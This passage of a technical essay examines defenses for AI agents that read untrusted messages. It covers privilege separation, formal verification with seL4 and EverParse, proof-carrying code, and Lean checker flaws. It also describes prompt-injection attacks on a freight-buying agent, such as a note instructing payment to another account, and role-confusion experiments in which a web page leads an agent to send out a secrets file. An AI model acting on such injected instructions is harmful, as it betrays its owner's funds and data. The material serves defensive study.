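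The protection also depends on the policies and the attacks. *A2M* (2026) tested a defense modeled on FIDES against other attacks on one model, and in three categories, between 11% and 23% of the attacks still succeeded.

### Numbers, lists and sentences

The version of FIDES in these tests did not force the quarantined model's answers into a fixed form. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested that restriction. Its quarantined agent may pass only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list to the privileged agent. Free text can stay in hidden variables, which the privileged agent never reads.

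A choice from a list carries less risk than a sentence because the developer wrote every item on the list. An attacker can make the quarantined agent pick the wrong item but can't add a new one. Numbers with a fixed range are similarly limited. If the price must be a whole number from 0 to 1,500, there are 1,501 possible answers, and the buyer can decide in advance what the agent should do with each. A 200-character text using only 26 letters and spaces has about 10²⁸⁶ possible values, which is too many to check, and some of them will be instructions.

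Jacob and colleagues allow whole numbers of any size. A large enough number could encode a sentence, for example with two digits per letter. The privileged model would have to decode the number before it could follow the sentence, so the risk is probably small, but a fixed range removes it with little downside.

They built three agents, and each needed a different restricted result:

- **Shopping.** The quarantined agent turns each customer review into two numbers, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent receives the median of each and the number of reviews. One malicious review can't issue an order and barely moves a median, but an attacker who writes most of the reviews can control it.
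- **Scheduling.** The quarantined agent reads the other person's e-mails and returns a list of proposed time slots. It has no access to the user's calendar, and the agent that does have access never reads the e-mails.
- **Fixing software.** The quarantined agent reads a bug report and returns the number of the faulty file and the line numbers. The privileged agent repairs the code without reading the report.

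| Task | Completed, unprotected | Completed, protected | Successful attacks, unprotected | Successful attacks, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The zero success rates follow mainly from the design, because the attacker's text never reaches the agent that acts. The researchers used one simple attack for each agent, which would be weak evidence if the defense depended on recognizing attacks.

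The loss of usefulness depended on the task. An agent can schedule a meeting from a list of times, and the protected agent did this as well as the unprotected one. But a file number and some line numbers give only the location of a bug, not what the program does wrong or what it should do instead, and completion fell by about 70%. Adding fields, such as the type of bug, might recover some of this loss. But bug reports are useful partly because they describe problems the programmers didn't expect, and a list written in advance won't include those.

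Restricting the types also does not keep out false information. Jacob and colleagues note that an attacker could still mislead a stock-trading agent by flooding social media with negative posts about a company.

### An unusual clause in the freight contract

A quarantined model can easily extract the price and pickup date from the freight contract, returning 1250 and 2026-12-14. An ordinary program checks that the price is no more than 1,500 and that the warehouse can accept the date. It can also compare both values with the signed quote, which reached the buyer as a typed message. If the carrier hides an instruction that makes the model report the wrong price, the comparison will catch the false price unless it matches the quote, in which case the agent might accept a contract whose actual price is higher.

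Suppose the contract also says that the buyer must pay 90 euros for every hour the driver waits, except when fog delays a truck that has already passed Ghent. The buyer might accept this if drivers rarely wait long at its dock. To decide, the agent needs to know how long drivers normally wait there, and whether anyone could later prove there was fog.

The agent could ask the quarantined model whether the contract contains any unusual charges. A yes-or-no answer can't pass an instruction to the agent, but the carrier's text can still make the quarantined model answer no. The agent would then follow its own rules correctly and sign a bad contract.

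A list of clause types would help with common terms. With fields for waiting charges and the hourly rate, the agent could compare the 90 euros with its usual costs. The exception for fog would have to go under "other", which wouldn't give the agent enough information to judge it.

The controller could instead show the clause to an employee. This keeps the text away from the privileged model, but the employee then has to read the unusual clauses from twenty carriers, and a carrier can word a clause to mislead a person too.

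The main model could instead read the clause itself. It might judge the clause well, but its conversation would then be untrusted, and a policy like those in FIDES would block it from signing or paying. The buyer would have to get a person's approval or give up the 250 euros it expected to gain from the deal.

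## What a machine-checked proof of an interface establishes

A confined contract reader protects the bank login only if the operating system really confines it, and a recognizer protects the program behind it only if the recognizer has no exploitable bugs of its own. Formal verification checks such claims by comparing what the code can do with a written specification of what it may do. The code refines the specification if it never does anything the specification doesn't permit:

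If the assumptions hold, then behaviors(code) ⊆ behaviors(specification)

A specification for the buyer's quote reader might allow it only to return a whole-number price from 0 to 1,500 or reject the message. If the code refines this specification, no message can make the reader crash, overwrite memory or return 1,501. But a reader that rejects every message also refines the specification, so a useful specification must also state which messages the reader has to accept.

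### The seL4 kernel

In 2009 the seL4 operating-system kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the original proof that it was correct took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). That is about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code.

Programs running on seL4 can use the kernel's objects only through capabilities. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe three security properties that researchers proved on top of the kernel's correctness:

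- **Authority confinement.** No component ever gains more authority than the system's access policy predicts.
- **Integrity.** No component can change data that the policy doesn't allow it to change.
- **Confidentiality.** In a suitably configured system, no component can learn about another without permission, except possibly through timing.

Suppose the contract reader and the buyer's agent run as separate components on seL4, and the reader's only authority over the agent is a capability to send it messages. An attacker who takes over the reader can then change nothing in the agent except its message buffer and the state of the thread that receives the message, whatever code the attacker runs. The agent still has to decide what to do with the message.

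For some processors, the proofs extend to the machine code, so the owner doesn't have to trust the compiler. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, despite constant testing and use. It did find defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the one for multicore processors. A buyer of a system that runs on seL4 therefore needs to know which version it uses and which proofs cover that version.

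### Two aircraft

A kernel is only a small part of a working system. In a program called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how much a verified kernel could protect. The program used a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself.

DARPA had a "red team" of professional hackers attack both aircraft before and after the changes. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that several attacks easily compromised the original quadcopter, including one that hijacked its unencrypted radio link. The red team compromised the original helicopter within an hour and, according to Klein and colleagues, could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

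Each aircraft has a flight computer, which flies it, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The helicopter's mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ as a single application on Linux, so a flaw in one part could expose all of it. That was too much code to verify, so the engineers rebuilt the system in stages.

The engineers first ran the old software unchanged in a virtual machine on top of seL4. Klein and colleagues stress that this step adds no security by itself. The engineers then split the software into isolated parts and gave each only the channels it needed. Finally, they rewrote the most important parts, including encryption and communication with the ground, in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux, and the engineers assumed that an attacker could take it over.

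On the quadcopter, one small component held the encryption keys and was the only route from the radio and the camera to the flight computer. Nobody had to verify the camera software to keep it away from the controls. But the engineers still had to connect the parts correctly, and a system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. A mistake in setting them up could create a security hole, so software generated the configuration from a description of the design, along with proofs that the configuration matched the description.

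The red team then tried to break into the helicopter again, with access to the design documents, the source code and the finished program. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the team had six weeks and failed. DARPA next gave the team control of the camera's partition, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The team had full administrator rights there but couldn't break into any other part of the helicopter. Klein and colleagues say the worst the team could have done was send false data to the mission manager, which therefore has to check whatever the camera software sends.

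In February 2017 the team repeated the test in flight, with a safety pilot on board (DARPA mentions two) who never touched the controls. One attack came from an infected USB device and was meant to spread through the mission computer and disable the camera. The other started in the camera software and was meant to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Neither attack affected flight safety.

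DARPA overstates what the team had proved when it writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. Klein and colleagues call the connection between the kernel's theorems and the security of the whole aircraft informal, and the helicopter's flight computer ran a commercial operating system without such proofs. The red team was more cautious. It found no memory corruption or breaks in isolation in the verified components, and it called the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack". The requirements did not guarantee that commands would get through if someone jammed the radio.

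The test is still strong evidence because the attackers could study the code for weeks and started inside the system, much as a carrier with a copy of the buyer's agent could. It also shows how to keep the amount of proof manageable. Klein and colleagues say that such systems can cost less to build than they would with traditional testing, provided the design enforces the security property. The savings shrink if security depends on many large components behaving correctly.

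### EverParse

The mission manager still has to read data from a camera that may be hostile, and DARPA blames faulty parsers for a significant share of successful attacks. EverParse, a tool from Microsoft, generates parsers together with proofs. The programmer describes the message format in a small language called 3D, and EverParse produces C code that checks messages against the description. A quote with a short note might look like this:

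```
typedef struct _QUOTE {
  UINT16 price      { price <= 1500 };
  UINT8  currency   { currency <= 2 };
  UINT16 noteLength { noteLength <= 200 };
  UINT8  note[:byte-size noteLength];
} QUOTE;
```

The parser rejects a price above 1,500 and a note whose stated length runs past the end of the message. The Heartbleed bug existed because OpenSSL lacked the second check.

Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues described the tool in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (2022). The proofs are automatic and show that the C code accepts exactly the messages in the format, never reads or writes outside its memory, never causes an arithmetic overflow, and never reads the same part of a message twice. The last property matters if the sender shares memory with the receiver, because the sender could otherwise let a price of 1,250 pass the check and then replace it with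 9,999 before the program used it.

Microsoft uses these parsers in Hyper-V, its software for running many virtual machines on one computer. The virtual machines may belong to customers who don't trust each other, and the machines' network messages pass through code in the Windows kernel. Swamy and colleagues specified nearly 100 kinds of message from four protocols, and the generated parsers were fast enough to replace the hand-written ones. In 2025 the developers extended the approach to CBOR, a compact binary counterpart of JSON. They proved that each value has only one valid encoding in CBOR's strict form, which removes one way for two programs to handle the same message differently.

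### Where a correct proof stops

A system with a correct proof can still fail if its specification leaves something out. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp 2026), AI agents wrote security software, including encryption routines and a chat client, in a language designed for automatic proof. The prover showed that selected encryption routines were fully correct, but for the rest it showed only that the code had no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list. A routine that encrypts data wrongly without crashing satisfies a specification that rules out only crashes. The prover missed some defects, which took human review, tests against known answers, and trials with other software to find and fix. The HACMS requirements deliberately left a gap of this kind by treating every command from an authorized user as legitimate, even one to crash the aircraft.

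An assumption can also be false. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The confidentiality proof also assumes that its hardware model includes every route by which information can leak. *What the Proofs Assume* states that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

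The seL4 project has found small defects in its assumptions about hardware and compilers and in the start-up code, even in verified versions of the kernel. A false hardware assumption could be serious, as Rowhammer attacks show. In these attacks, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighboring cells. Dullien's proof for the password server allowed for one such flip, but the seL4 proofs don't, so their guarantees no longer hold if one occurs in the kernel's memory.

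The third kind of failure comes from unverified code that runs alongside the verified code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes an attempt to break a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. The inputs exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run. The proof about zlib was sound, but the program people would use also included the runtime. The parser that Lean produced for CBCL depends on the same kind of supporting code.

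Engineers address the three failures differently. They can test an assumption, and they can verify a neighboring component or isolate it, as they did with the camera. An omission in the specification is harder to find because the prover has nothing to compare the specification with.

### The falling cost of proofs

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Eleven months later, Keles wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that this had already happened.

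AI models were already good at writing proofs when Kleppmann made his prediction. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested them on 849 proof tasks from system software written in Rust. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94%, averaging about $14 and 15 minutes per task, while the weakest model in the same setup, o4-mini, completed 17%. On 460 tasks without the helper lemmas, the intermediate results that a proof builds on, Opus completed 87%, at $52 each. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents did better than systems built for proving.

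Benchmark tasks come with the theorem already stated, so they leave out the work of stating it. Philipp's project included that work, and he estimates that supervising the agents cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. The prover checked 49,280 conditions.

In the largest project, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains the method. The libraries already had automated tests that fed them random inputs and checked for crashes. The researchers converted each test into a specification, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. Attempting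 the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parser.

These proofs are no shorter than the old ones, but they are practical because people no longer write them. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction.

Google DeepMind reported a similar result for the messaging app Signal in November. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, describe AI agents that verified the app's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions, in over three million lines of proof. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the total at 6.5 million lines and reports that the proof covers a test program that handles one-to-one sessions and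 messages, not the whole Signal library.

A recognizer for quotes and orders is tiny compared with any of these programs, so the effort required is no longer a good reason to leave one unverified.

### Who checks the specification

The technology theorist Eric Drexler expected this change. *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* argues that proofs suit AI because a simple program can check them, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the code. A model can try repeatedly, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, and each success becomes training data for the next model. A later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, predicts that AI will produce "rock-solid systems" this way.

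Drexler recognizes that someone has to supply the specification, and he divides the work into three cases. Everyone wants programs that don't crash or let intruders in, so specifying these properties takes almost no human effort. Specifying a replacement for an existing program may also take little, since the new program can copy the old one's behavior. For new functions, people have to decide what they want, while AI asks questions and points out consequences.

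The results of 2026 support him on the first case, because Claude proved the absence of crashes for the 123 libraries. They also give some support on the second, because Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for that format.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, are more cautious about letting AI do the whole job. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the answer, but their example is fair. An Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into formal models, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs were real but object that such a run doesn't show the code is correct, because a proof covers only the model and specification that a person or an AI chose to write.

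Keles adds that scrutiny by other researchers is becoming a weaker safeguard against poor specifications. Researchers studied projects like seL4 closely and built on them, which exposed mistakes. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, to far more than experts can review. He wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified" and state which properties of which program they have proved. He also doubts that specifications can capture what makes software correct as it gets closer to its users, because there is no formula for a good user interface.

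Drexler also writes that formal methods can make AI-generated code "absolutely trustworthy". This is an overstatement, since he says himself that it depends on correct specifications and working hardware. The objection from Tolmach and Klaus matters less for a narrow interface, though. The quote format above has four fields, and a freight manager could check in a few minutes that 1,500 is the right ceiling. A specification of how the agent should bargain, or which contract terms it may accept, would be much longer and involve choices that the manager has never had to write down. Writing such a specification falls under Drexler's third case. The 2026 proofs are weak evidence of how well AI can help with it, because most of the properties they covered were already available from tests, standards or the design of a protocol.

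## Rich messages accepted by a small checker

The proofs for seL4 and EverParse are about the receiver's own programs. A sender can also attach evidence to a message, which lets the receiver accept something far more complex than a four-field quote after a simple check. This works when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, but anyone who receives 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. No published method could factor a well-chosen 600-digit number in a practical time on today's computers, yet a laptop can multiply the two factors in well under a millisecond.

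The factors are a certificate, which is extra data that makes a claim easy to check. The receiver doesn't need to know how the sender found them or whether the sender is honest, but it does need the right check. If it didn't require both factors to be greater than 1, it would accept 1 and 8,051.

Fitting 40 crates of different sizes into a truck can similarly take a long search. If the carrier sends the position of every crate, the buyer's program only has to check that each crate is inside the truck and that none of the 780 pairs of crates overlaps.

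### Code that arrives with a proof

A program is a much riskier message than a list of positions. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed proof-carrying code, which lets an operating-system kernel run programs from senders it doesn't trust. It works in four steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a method for turning any program into a logical statement that the program is safe, the rules a proof may use, and the conditions the receiver guarantees when it starts the program.
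2. The sender works out the statement for its program, proves it, and sends the program together with the proof.
3. The receiver works out the statement again from the program that arrived and checks that the proof establishes it.
4. If the proof is valid, the receiver runs the program at full speed without any further checks.

In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and, eight bytes later, a data value. A visiting program may read both, but it may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. If the entry is at address a, the kernel guarantees:

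readable(a) ∧ readable(a+8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → writable(a+8))

The visiting program adds one to the data when the tag allows it. To save time it reads the tag in a roundabout way, at address a+8−8, so its safety statement is:

readable(a+8) ∧ readable(a+8−8) ∧ (value at a+8−8 ≠ 0 → writable(a+8))

The proof must show that the guarantee implies this statement for every address and all possible memory contents. The main step is that a+8−8 equals a. The processor's numbers wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so the policy allows this step only if a is a valid 64-bit value. The checker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds.

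If someone alters the program in transit, its safety statement will almost certainly change, and the proof will no longer match. The checker accepts an altered program only if it is still safe. A digital signature gives a weaker guarantee because it shows only who sent a program, and an unsafe program can also be signed.

The main experiment used packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. The policy let a filter read the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in machine-level code and measured them on a 175 MHz computer:

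| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Total size with proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| Packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The BSD Packet Filter, the usual method at the time, interpreted each filter and checked it as it ran, which was about ten times slower. The TCP filter made up the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on the researchers' network. The policy did not specify which packets a filter should accept, so a filter that accepted the wrong ones would also have passed.

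A proof also helps with the pricing program that might never output a price. Despite the halting problem, a checker can always tell whether a given proof shows that a given program finishes. The buyer would reject every program without a valid proof, even a harmless one whose author couldn't find a proof. Finding proofs was the main obstacle in 1996. The packet filters had no loops, and for a program with loops Necula and Lee had to write part of the reasoning by hand. AI models that write proofs have since removed much of that obstacle.

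Necula and Lee also suggested that a sender could propose a new policy, which the receiver would adopt after checking that it implied some basic notion of safety. One agent could then define a language and send others programs written in it, much as CBCL agents teach each other dialects. Appel and Felten (2001) extended the approach from memory safety to many security policies and showed how to ensure that a policy is consistent, which is essential because anyone can prove anything from contradictory rules.

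### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel through eBPF, a descendant of the BSD Packet Filter. The sender supplies no proof, so the kernel itself has to check that the program is safe. The kernel documentation, *eBPF verifier*, describes how the verifier simulates the program along every possible path and tracks the range of values that each register, or working memory cell, could hold.

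This analysis rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example in which a program writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes n bytes and the second at most 800 − n, so they always fit. But the verifier tracks the two lengths separately, each as a range from 0 to 800, so it allows for a total of 1,600 bytes and rejects the program.

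Making the analysis smarter makes the verifier larger. According to *SafeBPF* (2024), the eBPF verifier had more than doubled in size in four years. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that researchers had verified parts of it, but nobody had comprehensively examined whether its guarantees were sound. Attackers have used flaws in the verifier to get unsafe programs accepted, and most Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that the verifier has become a liability. Developers have also started getting around its limits by giving eBPF programs access to unsafe kernel functions that the verifier doesn't check.

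However, *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found that most of eBPF's known flaws were in the runtime, where accepted programs interact with the rest of the kernel, rather than in the verifier. The study combined kernel fixes, automated test reports and public vulnerability records. A proof about the submitted program wouldn't have prevented a bug in a kernel function that the program calls.

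### Thirteen bugs in a proof checker

*bpf* (Sun, 2025), a proposal to the Linux developers, combines the verifier with proof-carrying code. When the verifier can't show that an operation is safe, it writes the condition under which the program would reach that operation and fail the safety check. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that this condition is impossible, and the kernel checks the proof. The proof for the 800-byte buffer has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. Its central step is that n + (800 − n) = 800.

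The checker in this system, called BCF, is about 5,000 lines of C. An earlier project used more general proofs, but Cai and colleagues report that these turned out to be very large and the project ended. BCF keeps its proofs short with 50 rules. Some of these rules carry out whole calculations, and each one that does adds code that can be wrong.

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they tried to prove the BCF checker correct. It accepted some kinds of step without checking them, and other bugs made it read or write the wrong memory. One faulty multiplication rule holds for ordinary whole numbers but not for the kernel's fixed-size numbers, where a large product can wrap around and become negative. Anything can be proved from a false statement, so they could build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted for every safety condition.

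They replaced the checker with Keel, which accepts the same certificates and has a Lean proof of soundness. Keel also limits the time and memory spent on each certificate in proportion to its length, and rejects any certificate that exceeds these limits, so a sender can't stall the kernel with an endless proof. Overall, Keel was 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. On 1,588 eBPF program files, mostly from real projects, the two checkers gave the same verdicts, loading 1,226 and rejecting 362. Ordinary use would therefore have given little sign of the bugs, but someone looking for a bad certificate could have studied the published code and tried as many as they liked.

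Even with Keel, the trusted base includes the compiler, the researchers' model of the C language, and the eBPF verifier, which generates the condition that the certificate must refute. If the verifier generates the wrong condition, a valid certificate proves the wrong thing. AI tools helped write Keel's proofs and Lean checked them, so Keel's guarantee also depends on Lean.

### Proofs that nobody has read

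Lean lets readers accept a proof from a source they don't trust. Its small core checks every proof, and de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that other programs can check exported proofs independently. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results found by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing.

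The proof comes with a Lean version. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. A mathematician can still use the theorem, because Lean can check the proof without a readable explanation.

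The reader still has to trust the checker, and Lean's checker had two serious flaws in July 2026. Lean (2026) reports that Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. This flaw let a malicious program get any false theorem accepted, but only if the program ran in the same process as the checker. It did not affect the recommended procedure for suspicious proofs.

The other flaw did affect that procedure. On July 25 a repository appeared with a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Openwall (2026), a security site, reports that both Lean's own checker and an independent one, Nanoda, accepted the disproof. Nanoda didn't have Lean's bug, but Lean's developers explain that a proof could exploit that bug and an unrelated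 one in Nanoda at the same time. They released a fix on July 28, the day another researcher traced the false proof to the bug. De Moura, who created Lean, said that this would keep happening.

A second checker therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. These flaws justify installing updates and rechecking important proofs, but they give little reason to doubt the Unique Games proof in particular, since nobody has found such a trick in it.

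The reader also has to know what the formal statement means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's blog post, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because the checker will accept its proof.

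Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume that Lean had checked the paper's main theorem.

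With Lean's Comparator tool, the receiver writes the theorem and lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the proof may use, and the sender supplies only the proof. This stops the sender from substituting an easier theorem or adding a false axiom. Proof-carrying code divides the work the same way, with the receiver publishing the policy. Comparator doesn't help if the receiver can't tell whether its own statement is right. For a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the relevant definitions alone run to about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who had checked all of them.

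Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power and carry security risks. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blogger's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. It did compile on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The blogger made the first attempt in a sandbox, because compiling a Lean project can run code from its author, which could in theory delete files. A buyer that accepted proofs from carriers would need the same precaution. It would also have to keep any prose in the proof file away from its language model, because a valid proof can have a prompt injection in its comments.

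### What a carrier can certify

A certificate can establish only a property that someone has stated formally. The freight trade has some claims of this kind and some that no proof can settle:

| Claim | Possible certificate | What the buyer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The crates fit in the truck | A position for each crate | The measurements |
| The pricing program always outputs a price from 0 to 1,500 | A proof about the program | The checker and the policy |
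| The driver can arrive by 6 p.m. within the legal driving hours | A timetable with breaks | The estimated travel times |
| The carrier sent this quote | A signature | That nobody has stolen the carrier's key |
| The carrier has a truck | None, though a vehicle registry could sign a statement | The registry, and that the truck is free that day |
| The carrier will handle the crates carefully | None | The carrier |

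The claim about the truck is easy to write formally, for instance as "trucks ≥ 1", but a proof can only derive it from other statements, and someone eventually has to check the carrier's yard. If a registry signs the claim, the buyer has to trust the registry instead of the carrier. That may be an improvement, but the registry can be wrong or out of date.

It isn't even clear what statement the carrier should prove to show careful handling. The two sides could agree on something precise and measurable, such as a promise that a sensor in the truck will never record a shock above a certain limit. But that promise concerns a journey that hasn't happened yet, and a driver could keep it and still leave the crates out in the rain.

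## Harm done by valid messages

A message can pass every check the receiver makes and still do harm, even if no language model reads it. Many drones take orders from a ground station through MAVLink, a protocol with over 300 commands. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) studied three ways that well-formed commands from an authenticated sender can wreck a drone or its mission, all taken from earlier research and incident reports.

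Settings can be unsafe in combination even when each is within its permitted range. PX4, a common drone flight program, lets the ground station set the maximum speed at which the drone tips forward or back. The default is 220 degrees per second and the permitted maximum is 1,800. In an earlier study, setting it to 221 was enough to cause a crash when two related settings were high.

A valid command can also do harm if it is sent at the wrong moment. The documentation of ArduPilot, another flight program, lists conditions that should be met before the parachute opens, including that the drone isn't climbing. The software didn't enforce this condition, and researchers opened the parachute during a climb.

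The last of these began as an accident. A pilot had trouble uploading a route and sent a second one. Partway through the second route, the drone started following the first, because the failed uploads were still in its memory. An attacker could leave old routes there on purpose.

The helicopter in DARPA's tests would have been vulnerable to attacks like these, because under its requirements every authorized command counted as legitimate. Amorim and colleagues kept that project's main protection, which uses seL4 to isolate the flight software from the network software. They then added DATUM, a monitor that checks each command against extra rules before the flight software receives it. One rule limits the tipping speed based on related settings, and another blocks the parachute during a climb. The isolation is still necessary, because an attacker who took over the network software could otherwise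 bypass the monitor.

In tests with simulated drones, the monitor detected all three attacks. The researchers had written rules for exactly these attacks, so the tests don't show whether the monitor would catch an attack nobody had thought of. The full system raised the average message delay from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds with ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds with PX4. The monitor accounted for about 0.25 milliseconds of each increase.

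Stricter rules also block some good uses of a command. Amorim and colleagues point out that a skilled pilot might break the rules by opening the parachute to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash.

### Four versions of a freight message

With language models, a valid message can do harm in more ways. Suppose the buyer has hired the carrier to collect load 4471, and the carrier's next message is in the correct format and has a valid signature. It could still be any of these:

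| Kind of harm | Message to the buyer's agent | What goes wrong | What the buyer could improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful but permitted command | "Move the pickup to Sunday at 3 a.m." | The agent accepts, the dock is closed, and the buyer owes 90 euros for every hour the driver waits | The rules on which changes to accept |
| Lie | "Our truck is at your gate." | There is no truck | Its evidence about trucks |
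| Manipulation | "The price is now 1,450 euros, and you have two minutes to decide." | The agent hurries and ignores a cheaper quote it already has | The way the agent makes decisions |
| Prompt injection | A note with an instruction to pay a different account | The agent follows the note as if its owner had written it | The agent's ability to tell its owner's instructions from other text |

The second message would be useful if the truck really were at the gate, so the harm comes from its being false. The two-minute deadline might be genuine and still rush the agent into a bad deal. A careful employee could avoid that mistake by looking at the other quotes, but could not tell from the message alone that the truck was missing.

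The permitted command and the injection both ask the agent to act, but they differ in whether the carrier has the right to ask. Suppose the buyer's interface has a field where carriers can update their bank details. A request in that field to pay a new account is a permitted command, and if it leads to a loss, the fault is in the buyer's rules. The same request in a note is an injection, because the buyer never agreed to take payment instructions from notes.

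Some messages are both lies and prompt injections. "Your manager has approved 1,450 euros" is a lie if the manager has not approved it. It is also a prompt injection if the agent treats the sentence itself as the approval. Checking whether the manager actually approved the amount would defeat both.

### Why language models mix up data and instructions

An ordinary program keeps its instructions in its code and the carrier's note in a separate variable. A language model receives everything, including its owner's request, the note and its own earlier reasoning, as one string of text and predicts how the string continues.

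Software inserts labels called role tags into the string to mark which parts come from the system's developer, the user, the model itself, or a tool such as a web browser. Training is supposed to teach the model to follow instructions in user text and to treat tool text only as information. But the tags are part of the same input, and nothing forces the model to rely on them.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these tags. They put ordinary web passages inside each of five tags in turn, for system, user, reasoning, reply and tool text. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use the model's internal activity to identify the tag around a piece of text. Because the passages were identical under every tag, the probe could learn only how the tags themselves affect that activity.

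Researchers tried the probe on a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning. It scored 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as user text. The model was identifying its own reasoning almost entirely by how it was written, not by the tags.

This also happened with user text, which matters more for injections. Across four models and 200 real conversations, text written by users still scored between 76% and 88% as user text after the researchers tagged it as coming from a tool. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion and compare it to guessing a stranger's profession from their speech and clothes instead of checking their ID, which fails if the stranger is in disguise.

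One experiment tested whether role confusion leads to successful attacks. An agent with access to a file of secrets was given a web page to summarize, and the page contained a request to send the file to an outsider. The request stayed the same across 1,000 trials, but its presentation varied, and a probe measured how strongly the model represented it as user text. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group of trials with the lowest scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

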